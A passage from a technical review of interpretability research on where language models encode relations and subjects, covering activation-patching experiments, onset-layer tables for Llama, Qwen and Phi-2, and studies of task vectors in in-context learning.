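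The model encoded the request at an earlier token, the word for the shape. There, attention heads match the requested shape against the image, and other heads then carry the resulting location to the final token, a colon. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced only the queries of eight heads at the shape word, the model followed the donor's request in 81% of cases. The final token in this model therefore never has to encode the request. If every image had used the same arrangement, a three-outcome test would have counted the location as a request.

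The same problem arises with text. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine language models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, lists of facts such as "Pete loves pie". They paired prompts so that different kinds of transfer lead to different answers. In one pair, the donor's question is what Ann loves. She comes second in the donor's list and loves pie. In the receiver's list, Ann comes first and loves ale, Joe comes second and loves jam, and Pete loves pie.

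If the final-token patch moves the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". This is the request transfer that Variengien and Winsor were looking for. If the patch moves Ann's place in the list, the answer should be "jam". If it moves a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie", which is also the donor's answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to distinguish that pointer from a finished prediction.

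In the smallest Gemma 2 model, with lists of 20 facts, position in the list almost entirely determined the answer when the donor's question pointed to the first or last fact. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the other two kinds of transfer mattered more. Many of the remaining errors were facts near the indicated position. A calculation combining all three signals matched the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. A final-token state can therefore carry both a request and pointers, in proportions that depend on the text.

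This weakens the simplest reading of ORION but probably doesn't overturn it. Putting the question first moves every word of the story to a later position, so a pointer to an absolute position would fail when moved between the two templates. A pointer based on the order of mention could still work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also varied which person the question was about but not what it asked about that person, so their results are more informative about how models look up items than about how they represent relations.

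### When the answer is not in the prompt

In most ORION tasks the answer is in the prompt, and the later layers only have to find and copy it. The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the answer, or a list or image that a pointer could refer to. A successful transplant between prompts like this one would be better evidence that the final token represents a relation.

Variengien and Winsor include two factual-recall datasets. They treat the relation as the request and the subject as the text, although the subject is only a name and the facts about it are in the model's weights. They couldn't use CounterFact, the source of the prompts in Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments, because many of its relations apply only to some subjects (a person has no capital city, for example). Their own datasets use relations that apply to every subject in the set.

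Middle-layer patches also moved the relation and left the subject unchanged in these tasks. In the France and Japan example, this corresponds to putting the state from "The language of France is" into "The capital of Japan is" and getting "Japanese". The donor prompt doesn't mention Japan, so the later layers must bring in information about Japan from the position of the word "Japan". That position has already taken in the word "capital", but it still supplies enough information to produce a language. Variengien and Winsor note that this agrees with Geva and colleagues' three-step account.

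The agreement depends on prompts in which the relation reaches the final token at an earlier layer than the subject. If both arrive at the same layer, no layer has the relation alone, and moving a whole-state patch to later layers changes its result directly from no effect to the donor's answer. Agarwal's experiments track the transfer of the relation and the subject separately. One way to avoid this problem is to patch only part of the state.

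Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did so for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of months plays the part of the relation here, and the starting month that of the subject. They trained a method called distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions in the final-token state that carries one of the two. If the columns of a matrix R are those directions, and h_o and h_c are the receiver's and donor's states, the patched state is

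h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The intervention replaces the part of the receiver's state that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part of the donor's, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the donor is "five months after August" and the receiver is "two months after April", moving the number should give September, and moving the starting month should give October. Without the intervention, the receiver's answer is June and the donor's is January, so all four answers are different.

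The number of months reached the final token at layer 15. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, the researchers could move either the number or the starting month with more than 95% accuracy, using about eight directions. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patches that moved the result became fully effective. Some success is expected because the search is trained to produce the intended answers. But the same training failed at other layers, which suggests that the search found something specific to these layers.

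At layer 18, the result is still a number rather than a month. When Feucht and colleagues moved it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of six and eight, because August is the eighth month. It answered 14 or, oddly, 114 in more than 60% of cases, and never gave a month. A later layer converts the 14 into February. In another months prompt, the same patch would therefore give "February" and look like a copy of the donor's finished answer. So the last of the three outcomes can occur when the final token contains the answer itself, an intermediate result, or just the relation and the subject before the model has combined them.

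### Moving only the difference between two operations

Patching a whole state copies everything in the donor's state, and directions found by training depend on the training. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) avoids both problems by subtracting one state from another. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sets of 16 symbols: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and the four-digit binary numbers. The model had to name the next symbol, the previous symbol or the mirror image in the sequence.

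For a symbol x in the source set S, Shan computes the difference between the states for two operations A and B,

Δ(x) = h_S(B, x) − h_S(A, x)

and adds it to the state for operation A on a different symbol in another set. The second symbol's position in its set is always x + 5, wrapping round after 15. For example, the state for "previous" on the number 3 minus the state for "next" on 3 gives a difference vector. Shan adds it to the state of a prompt that asks for the letter after i. If the vector carries the change of operation, the answer should shift from j towards h. Neither letter is an answer in the donor prompts, so a copied answer can't produce this shift.

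Shan tested 36 combinations of wording, pair of sets and pair of operations. Before looking at the final data, Shan fixed the combinations, the controls and the criteria for success in a private record, not a public registry. Shan used one round of tests to choose the layers and a separate round to check the results. Five combinations passed the first round and three passed the second. Only one, the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters at layers 20 and 21 of 28, passed both.

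Only one of the 36 combinations succeeded, but most never reached the patching stage. To qualify, the model had to get at least 14 of 16 symbols right for both operations in both sets. Only 12 combinations met this requirement in the first round and six in the second. The test provides little evidence about the others, because an experimenter can't transfer an operation that the model doesn't perform reliably.

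For the combination that passed, adding the difference shifted the log-probability by 55% as much as changing the request in the prompt would have (95% confidence interval 46 to 65%). Random vectors of the same length produced about 3%. Differences taken from a wrong pair of operations produced about 29%, so roughly half of the effect wasn't specific to the intended change. Some of that half may come from features that all these differences share. The specific part was larger from integers to letters (37 percentage points) than from letters to integers (16 points).

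Even the specific part has another possible explanation. For any symbol, "previous" gives an answer two places before "next", so the difference vector could mean "two places back" and act on a partly computed answer rather than carry an operation. Shan made this less likely by choosing layers before the point at which patches began to carry over finished answers. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama computes a number several layers before it forms the final word, so an intermediate result could be present before that point. The wrong-operation control wouldn't detect such a shift, because the other pairs of operations don't move every answer by the same two places in the same direction.

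## At what depth the relation and the answer take control

Variengien and Winsor showed that transplanting a middle-layer state at the final token can carry a request into another prompt. Agarwal measured the depth at which the relation in that state starts to determine the output, and the depth at which the particular answer does. To do this, Agarwal patched the final token at every other layer of four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Llama-3-8B (32), Qwen2.5-3B (36) and Phi-2 (32).

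The eight families of prompts all have the same simple form as "The capital of France is". The answer is the capital or official language of a country, the past tense or present participle of a verb, the opposite or comparative of an adjective, the plural of a noun, or the symbol of a chemical element. Agarwal calls the subject (the country, verb, adjective, noun or element) the "entity".

### Relation transfer and entity transfer

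In the relation transfer test, the donor and receiver prompts share a subject. The final-token state from "The language of France is" replaces the one in "The capital of France is", and the patch succeeds if the answer becomes French. In the entity transfer test, the two prompts share a relation. The donor is "The capital of Japan is", and the patch succeeds if the answer becomes Tokyo. Agarwal defines the onset of each kind of transfer as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeds 0.4 and stays above it at the next tested layer, which excludes single-layer spikes.

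| Model | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap in layers | Gap in tested steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Phi-2 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 5 |

The gaps that Agarwal gives as 10 to 16 "tested layers" are differences between layer numbers. Only every other layer was tested, so the gaps amount to five to eight tested layers. The corresponding percentages, 31 to 44% of each model's depth, are correct because they are calculated from the layer numbers (10 out of 32 is 31%). Each onset could also be one layer earlier than the table shows, since the layer before it wasn't tested.

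The two onsets probably come from slightly different prompts. The entity curve averages all eight families, while the relation curve averages six pairs of relations. The success rates in the control experiments are consistent with 132 cases, the combined size of the country, verb and adjective families. Plurals and chemical symbols have no second relation for the same subjects, so the relation tests probably couldn't include them.

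Relation transfer alone can't rule out that the patch copied the finished word "French", but the entity transfer results make this unlikely in the middle layers. If the final token contained the finished answer at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, patching from "The capital of Japan is" at that layer should produce "Tokyo", but it almost never does.

### Paris, French or Japanese

A more direct test changes both the relation and the subject. Agarwal put the final-token state from "The language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is" and sorted the answers into Paris (no effect), French ("relation wins", in Agarwal's labels), Japanese ("entity wins") and everything else.

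In Llama-3-8B, a patch in the first few layers has little effect. The French outcome then becomes more common and peaks at layer 14. The Japanese outcome overtakes it at layer 18 and peaks at layer 24. The other models go through the same stages at different depths. In the table, "French" and "Japanese" stand for the corresponding answers in every family.

| Model | French peaks | Japanese overtakes | Japanese peaks |
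|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 32 | 34 |
| Phi-2 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

The layer at which Japanese overtakes French is never more than two layers from the entity onset.

In Agarwal's controls, replacing the state with random noise produced French or Japanese in at most 0.8% of cases, and replacing it with the receiver's own state left the answer unchanged in at least 99.2%. Patching from an unrelated prompt produced French in at most 3%, so the model doesn't simply answer "French" whenever something stops it from answering "Paris".

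A wrong-entity control repeats the relation transfer test with a donor that has a different subject. At the best layer in each model, the patched model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject in 79 to 86% of cases and gave the donor's answer in at most 11%. Agarwal treats this as convergent evidence because the control peaks at the same layer as the conflict test in all four models. But both tests patch "language of Japan" into "capital of France", so they are nearly the same experiment and their agreement adds little evidence.

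The middle-layer result is still strong, because neither a general disturbance nor a copied answer can explain why the model outputs "French" about four times in five.

### The subject or the finished answer

In the late layers, the donor's complete answer takes over. The phrase "Entity wins" suggests that control has passed from the relation to the subject, but French and Japanese are both languages. The donor's relation determines the kind of answer in both cases, and only the country changes.

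As in the request-patching experiments, patching the whole state can't show whether the final token already contains "Japanese" or only the donor's relation and subject, not yet combined. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (2025) notes more generally that a patch overwrites everything the state received from earlier layers, so it doesn't reveal whether a component is extracting new information or passing on an earlier result.

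In Agarwal's experiments with unrelated donor prompts, copying a donor's state into a late layer made the model give the donor's answer in up to 92 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Since the receiving prompt was about something else entirely, the copied state probably already contained the finished answer, at least near the end of the network.

Fierro and colleagues ran a similar conflict test on 1,000 pairs of prompts in each of their three multilingual models. With the capital of France as donor and the language of Germany as receiver, for example, patches at earlier layers transferred the donor's relation and produced Berlin, while patches at later layers produced the donor's own answer, Paris. The researchers also decoded what each attention and feedforward layer added to the final token. The switch from Berlin to Paris coincided with the layers whose output most often decoded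 to the answer. This suggests that the answer enters the final token at those layers. If it had entered earlier in some hidden form, patches at earlier layers should already have produced it.

"Entity onset" probably marks the depth at which the answer, or something close to it, reaches the final token. Some models may have a short stage where both pieces of information needed for the answer are present but not yet combined, as Feucht and colleagues found for questions about months in Llama 3.1 8B.

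Agarwal doesn't separately report the outcome Tokyo, which would mean that the subject had moved without the relation. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) measured the equivalent outcome in Llama 2 7B using translation, where the output language corresponds to the relation and the word's meaning to the subject. The donor task was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the receiver task was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese.

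With patches up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. With patches at layers 12 to 16 it gave the Italian word for lemon, and with later patches the Italian word for book. It never gave the Chinese word for book. This is expected if the language arrives first, because a patch late enough to move the meaning also moves the language. We therefore cannot infer from the absence of a "Tokyo" outcome whether the final token ever holds the subject in a separate form.

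### Word order and earlier measurements

All eight of Agarwal's templates name the relation before the subject. The relation might take control first just because the model reads it first.

An earlier study makes this unlikely. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used prompts of the form "Given France, the capital of this one is", in which the subject comes first. They transplanted the final token's states from the first layer up to a movable end point, in a model with 32 layers. (This should be equivalent to patching only the last of those layers, because nothing else reads the earlier states at the final position.)

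With the end point at layers 9 to 17, the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject in 82 to 91% of cases, depending on which of ten relations was tested, and gave the donor's own answer in 3 to 9%. With the end point at layers 18 to 32, it applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject in only 2 to 6% of cases and gave the donor's own answer in 87 to 98%. With the end point before layer 5, it gave neither answer.

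Wang and colleagues also applied causal tracing to Mistral-7B-Instruct, adding noise to either the subject or the relation words. Restoring the final token's state at layers 4 to 15 repaired only the damage from noise on the relation words. From layer 16 onward, restoring it repaired the damage in both cases.

The order was therefore known for factual prompts before Agarwal's work, and it holds when the subject comes first. Agarwal extends the finding to grammatical relations and to more models, and measures the gap with an explicit rule.

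### How much the gap depends on the threshold

The size of that gap is much less secure than the order. Agarwal repeated the calculation with four thresholds, with these gaps in layers:

| Model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The relation takes control before the answer in all 16 combinations, but these come from reading each model's curves in four ways across four models, so they are not 16 independent tests. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap shrinks to four layers, or two tested steps, at the highest threshold.

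Between the lowest and highest thresholds, the relation onset moves by 8 to 10 layers, while the entity onset moves by at most two. Relation transfer builds up slowly, unlike the abrupt arrival of the answer. This could mean that the relation gains influence gradually in every prompt, or that it takes over suddenly but at different depths for capitals, tenses and opposites. An average over six pairs of relations can't distinguish these possibilities.

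Small samples make the exact onset even less reliable. The families contain between 12 and 33 cases, so in the smallest, one case changes the success rate by about 8 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, relation transfer passes 0.4 at layer 6 but doesn't stay above 0.5 until layer 14, so a few different answers could move its onset by several layers.

The scoring may also exaggerate how abruptly the answer appears. A patch counts as a success only if the intended answer becomes the model's top choice. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing measures hide partial effects and can attribute the whole effect to whichever contribution crosses the threshold. Information about Japan could raise the score of "Tokyo" over several layers before it overtakes "Paris", and entity transfer would stay near zero until then. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the two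 answers' logits, which would show the gradual rise.

### Available at the subject, not yet at the final token

Entity transfer may fail in early layers only because the model hasn't yet computed anything about the country. Agarwal tested this by comparing two patches on 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects. One patch replaced the state at the final token, and the other replaced the state at the subject, for example by putting the state at "Japan" into the position of "France".

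In the early and middle layers, patches at the subject changed the answer to the donor's in 90 to 100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% (two of the 83) at the final token. In the late layers, patches at the final token succeeded in 88 to 97% of cases and patches at the subject in only 2 to 4%. The reversal happened at layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 to 26 in Phi-2, close to the entity onset in each model.

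Agarwal concludes that the routing of the information comes late, not the knowledge itself. The late half of the experiment supports the claim about routing well, because once replacing "France" no longer changes the answer, the final token must already have the information it needs from that position. Dumas and colleagues saw the same shift in translation, where replacing the states of the word to be translated stopped working at around layer 16, just as the donor's meaning took over at the final token.

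Replacing the state in early layers gives weaker evidence about knowledge. Replacing the state at "France" before the first layer is the same as typing "Japan" in the prompt instead, and every layer can still help retrieve "Tokyo". Success therefore shows that the position identifies the country, but doesn't show that it already contains the country's capital.

Hochman and colleagues ran a stricter test on 2,000 facts in each of two models. They copied the subject's state at one layer into all the layers above it, which stops any further processing at that position, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers. So the subject's state is usually ready long before the layers at which Agarwal's models commit to an answer. (The models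 aren't the same, but Llama-3-8B also has 32 layers, and its entity onset is at layer 20.)

Their other results complicate the idea of a single late transfer. In one variant, they used a different subject's states in the layers up to that point and inserted the correct state only above it. Llama then failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. So in many prompts, later positions also depend on information they take from the subject in earlier layers.

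Agarwal's distinction between information being available and controlling the output is useful, but "available" here means only that the information doesn't yet control the output from the final token. In the early layers, the information at "France" does control the output, in the sense that changing it changes the answer. This differs from information that a probe can decode but that doesn't reliably change the output when an experimenter alters it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found such a case in Gemma, a Google model, for a signal of whether earlier gains or losses had been realised.

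Agarwal made no matching comparison between the final token and the word that names the relation. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, made a similar comparison using tasks whose answers are in the prompt, such as returning the value listed under "fruit" or the first letter of a word. In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, replacing the state at the instruction word (for example, replacing the state for "fruit" with the state for "metal") usually changed the answer up to a certain layer and rarely did so after it. In the largest model, patches at the final token had almost no effect before that layer and began to change the answer only after it.

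Pola and Balasubramanian located the change by splitting the layers where two flat lines, one on each side, best fit the success rates. This avoids an arbitrary threshold but assumes a single jump, and Agarwal's relation curves rise too gradually to fit that assumption. Pola and Balasubramanian's tasks also exclude factual recall, and in their "fruit" task the instruction word is a key to look up, which is closer to a subject than to a relation.

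### Steering in the middle and late layers

Agarwal's last experiment steers the final-token state by adding relation or entity directions to it. Each relation direction is an average over many pairs of prompts, while each entity direction comes from a single pair of prompts with the same relation. The table gives the share of cases in which each direction, added at strength 1, produced the intended answer.

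| Model | Relation, middle | Relation, late | Entity, middle | Entity, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63% | 61% | 7% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 59% | 16% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62% | 41% | 1% | 43% |
| Phi-2 | 68% | 76% | 25% | 86% |

Random directions succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases.

The entity results follow the patching results closely, perhaps too closely to count as an independent check. If h_r is the receiver's state and h_d the donor's, adding their full difference gives

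h_r + (h_d − h_r) = h_d

which is the donor's state itself. An entity direction built from the same pair on which it is tested would therefore just repeat the patch, unless the experimenter rescales it. The relation directions don't have this problem to the same degree, because they average over many subjects.

The relation directions remain effective in the late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B they were almost as effective there as in the middle layers, and in Phi-2 they were more effective. Adding the difference between "language" and "capital" can therefore still change the answer from Paris to French at depths where the answer at the final token is largely settled. Later layers may still be applying the relation to the state's information about France. Alternatively, the direction may raise the scores of all languages, while the remaining information about France favours French.

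Agarwal proposes that the relation persists in the late layers but the entity overrides it when the two conflict. The conflict test doesn't really show this, since its late answer, Japanese, still fits the donor's relation. A simpler explanation is that steering leaves the receiver's information about France in place, whereas a patch replaces it with the donor's information about Japan. Both the subject and the relation therefore matter in the late layers.

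### What patching adds to attention knockout

Knockout had already suggested that relation words matter earlier than the subject in GPT-2, but the only evidence was a fall in the probability of the answer, which can have other causes. The conflict test instead predicts a specific new answer. If the model answers "French", the final token must have received the donor's relation in a form that works with another country. The relation may have reached it directly or through the state at "Japan". The indirect route is hard to rule out with knockout, and patching doesn't identify it either.

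Lu and colleagues ran their knockout experiments on the 3B size of Llama 3.2, so their results can be roughly compared with Agarwal's for Llama-3.2-3B. They found that blocking either the subject or the relation word did the most damage at layers 10 to 20. Agarwal's entity onset, at layer 18, falls near the end of that range, as does the point at which patches at the subject stop working. The relation onset fits less well because it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 it falls at layer 14, inside the range, but at 0.4 it falls at layer 6, before the relation word appears to matter most.

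## Task vectors: one hidden state that stands for the examples

A prompt can convey a relation through examples, without naming it. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", a language model will usually answer "Rome", although the word "capital" never appears. The model infers the task from the pattern across the examples, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

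Hendel, Geva and Globerson found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) that a single hidden state at the last arrow can often replace all the examples. They call this state a task vector.

### Extracting and inserting the vector

The model first reads several examples, then a dummy query whose answer the experimenter doesn't need. In "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", the dummy query is Egypt. The experimenter saves the state at the last arrow after layer L. The model then reads "Italy →" with no examples, and the experimenter replaces the state at that arrow after layer L with the saved one. If the model answers "Rome", the saved state carried the relation.

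If S stands for the examples, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the model's normal output, the hypothesis is that

T([S, x]) ≈ f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

The first L layers carry out A, which turns the examples into the task vector θ. The remaining layers carry out f, which applies θ to the query.

The dummy query matters because the arrow can attend to the query at every layer. A state taken from a prompt that ends in "Italy →" might already contain "Rome", and patching it would then reveal nothing about the relation. With Egypt as the dummy query, a copied answer would be "Cairo". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query instead, but the model then performed poorly. The second prompt leaves out the examples so that the later layers can't get the relation by attending to them.

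This is nearly the same experiment as request-patching, except that the receiver contains no request. That makes it easier in one way, because nothing in "Italy →" competes with the donor's state. But the donor never names the relation either, so the state can't simply be a copy of the word "capital". (Researchers now often average the arrow's state over many prompts and add the result to the receiver's state, a variant described in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025).)

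### How much accuracy the vector keeps

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with single-token answers. Four are factual relations: country to capital, location to continent, person to native language, and location or person to religion. The other 14 are six operations on letters or lists, four translation tasks, and four tasks about verb forms, plurals and antonyms. The models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion.

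They chose the layer L for each model using separate data. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three LLaMA models, although these have 32, 40 and 60 layers. Using a much larger set of tasks, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, found the peak at around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen-3-8B. The Llama-3-8B peak is close to Agarwal's result for the same model, where a relation named in the prompt transferred best at layer 14. A relation that the model infers from examples therefore seems to become transferable at about the same depth as one named in the prompt.

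On average, the task vector kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the query alone gave 10 to 20% accuracy. The table shows some results for LLaMA 13B.

| Task | Query alone | Query and task vector | Query and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Location to continent | 1% | 70% | 80% |
| Location to religion | 10% | 74% | 84% |
| Person to language | 2% | 76% | 88% |
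| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| First item in a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Last item in a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

The four factual relations kept 86 to 98% of their normal accuracy, so the method works about as well for them as for the average task. Some tasks did much worse in some models. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, English-to-Spanish translation reached 26% accuracy with the task vector, compared with 76% with the examples themselves.

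If the vector represents the task, it shouldn't depend much on which examples or dummy query produced it. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. We would expect this from a relation code, but vectors that encoded only the kind of answer, such as a city, would also form clusters.

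### When the vector conflicts with the examples

In normal use the examples stay in the prompt, so the later layers could use them directly instead of the state at the arrow. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the task vector of another.

| Examples in the prompt | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
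|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly followed the vector. The verb result is the most convincing, because the competing examples barely reduced the vector's effect. The list result is weaker evidence, since all three LLaMA models choose the first item at least 77% of the time without any examples. Erasing the state for "last item" might have been enough to restore that default. Hendel and colleagues don't report how often the patched model still performed the task in the examples, so the other 22 or 23% of answers in the first two rows could reflect partial influence from the prompt or plain errors.

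None of the three pairs involves a factual relation. The nearest factual equivalent is Agarwal's conflict test, where the prompt named the relation and the donor's relation also overrode it at middle layers.

### The vector as a blended example

Hendel and colleagues didn't explain how the model builds the vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that the vector acts as a single example, formed as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt (the Linear Combination Conjecture). Patching the vector into "Italy →" would then be much like putting one worked example before it.

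Their mathematics describes a simplified transformer, whose attention has no softmax, that learns to solve regression problems. Each prompt has its own hidden matrix W, and the examples are pairs of vectors with yᵢ = Wxᵢ. Earlier theoretical work showed that one attention layer can solve such a problem by forming the estimate

W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and predicting W′x for a new input x. This amounts to one step of gradient descent, starting from zero. Each term yᵢxᵢᵀ is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its outputs lie on a single line. The sum of n terms can have a rank of up to n, so more examples allow the model to represent richer mappings.

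Dong and colleagues then place an initially empty arrow token between each input and output. They prove that the training loss has critical points, where the gradient vanishes, at which the arrow collects a weighted sum of the examples:

x_β = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and y_β = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

The mapping is linear, so y_β = Wx_β and the blend is itself a correct example. But when the blend is the only example, the model's estimate is W′ ∝ y_βx_βᵀ, which has rank one however many examples were blended.

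Such blends don't improve predictions in the simplified model, so it isn't obvious why training should produce them. Dong and colleagues show that they become useful if training randomly drops tokens, because the arrows then hold backup copies of the examples. Developers don't always train large models with dropped tokens, but they suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb the states in a similar way. This part of the explanation is speculative.

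There is some evidence of the same process in real language models. Dong and colleagues multiplied attention weights by their gradients to estimate which connections mattered for the answer. At layer 10, each example's output token took information mainly from its own pair. At layer 12, the last arrow token took information from the outputs of all the examples. Inserting a task vector worked best at the next layer, layer 13. When they altered one example at a time, altering later examples changed the vector more than altering earlier ones, as their theory predicts for models whose tokens cannot attend to later tokens.

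### Mappings that run both ways

If the conjecture is right, task vectors will fail on any task that sends x to y and y back to x, unless y = x or y = −x. A rank-one matrix puts all its outputs on one line, so x and y must both lie on that line, and y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues built tasks of this kind by combining a mapping with its inverse. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the model has to switch the case of each letter. They tested Llama 7B with ten examples per prompt.

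| Two-way task | Examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Present and gerund | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 70% | 47% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |
| Copying | 100% | 98% |

For the first five tasks, the vector scored 70 to 99% when the examples ran in only one direction. With both directions mixed, the model using the vector confused them. In the letter task, for example, it could produce the right letter, but in upper or lower case almost at random. The vector still worked for copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues match to the two exceptions, y = x and y = −x. The letter task gives the clearest result because the model performs it perfectly from examples. The French result is less informative because the model scored only 54% even with the examples.

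Taken literally, however, the mathematics rules out far more than two-way tasks. A rank-one matrix can only return multiples of one output vector, so it couldn't give Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan unless the vectors for the two answers pointed in the same or opposite directions. It also couldn't convert the 26 lowercase letters to uppercase, yet the task vector did this with 91% accuracy. The later layers probably do most of the mapping, using what the model learned in training, and the vector only has to indicate which mapping to use. Two-way tasks may then fail for the simpler reason that a blend of examples running in opposite directions doesn't clearly indicate either mapping.

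No two-way task in this test is a factual relation. A factual version would mix "France → Paris" with "Tokyo → Japan".

### Comparison with one real example

If the vector acts as a single example, it should be about as useful as one. This was true in the simplified transformers, but the results are more mixed for Llama 13B, where the vectors were built from ten examples.

| Tasks | One real example | Task vector, no examples |
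|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Letters and lists | 73.7% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| Grammar and antonyms | 56.2% | 85.2% |
| Two-way | 44.8% | 50.7% |

The two are nearly equal on knowledge tasks, the category that covers factual relations, but on other tasks the vector is better by 6 to 29 percentage points. One real example is often ambiguous ("Macron → French" could be about a language or a nationality), and ten examples can resolve this before the model forms the vector. The conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* fits these numbers better. It renames the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the vector as one example distilled from the originals, without specifying a linear combination.

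Dong and colleagues also tried to overcome the limit by inserting a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt with one to four examples. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points on two-way tasks and by at most 1.8 points on knowledge tasks, compared with a single vector at the last arrow. These gains are about as large as the variation between repeated trials, so they don't show that several vectors remove the limit.

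Further evidence that examples add up comes from function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of selected attention heads. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a weighted sum of the vectors for the separate examples closely approximates the vector for the whole prompt. The weights vary because the model attends more to examples that are informative and unambiguous given the others.

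Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt. In Llama-3 8B, the task vectors from these prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, at positions that followed the proportions of the mixture. When they patched in a weighted average of two tasks' vectors, λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂, the model gave substantial probability to the answers of both tasks. It also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a mixed prompt, so averaging two vectors doesn't fully reproduce what the model does with mixed examples. These experiments used copying, addition and translating numbers, not factual relations.

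### Tasks with several steps

Tikhonov and colleagues looked for other limits using 3,096 tasks derived from a public collection of instructions. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for format and correctness. Single-step tasks, such as turning a sentence into a command, often worked nearly as well with the vector as with examples. Tasks that required several operations, such as labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech, often did no better with the vector than with no help, although the tested model could perform them from examples.

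They suggest this is because the model uses a separate vector for each step. To test this, they asked Llama-3-8B to extract the colour, city and model from descriptions of cars. While it wrote its answer, they replaced its layer-15 state with states from different positions in the answer to an earlier example. In the case they show, the state from just before the example's colour made the model give the new car's colour, and the state from just before the example's city made it give the new car's city. This resembles moving a relation between subjects, except that the attributes are in the prompt, not in the model's weights.

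The collection contains few simple factual relations, partly because Tikhonov and colleagues required each task to have at least 30 different inputs, so they excluded questions such as which city is the largest on a given continent.

### Models trained from scratch

Capitals, translations and plurals appear many times in pretraining data, so it is hard to tell why task vectors arise in pretrained models. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small GPT-2-style transformers on artificial tasks. In the main task, each prompt has a vector w that the model isn't shown, and the model must learn from examples to output the product wᵀx for a new x.

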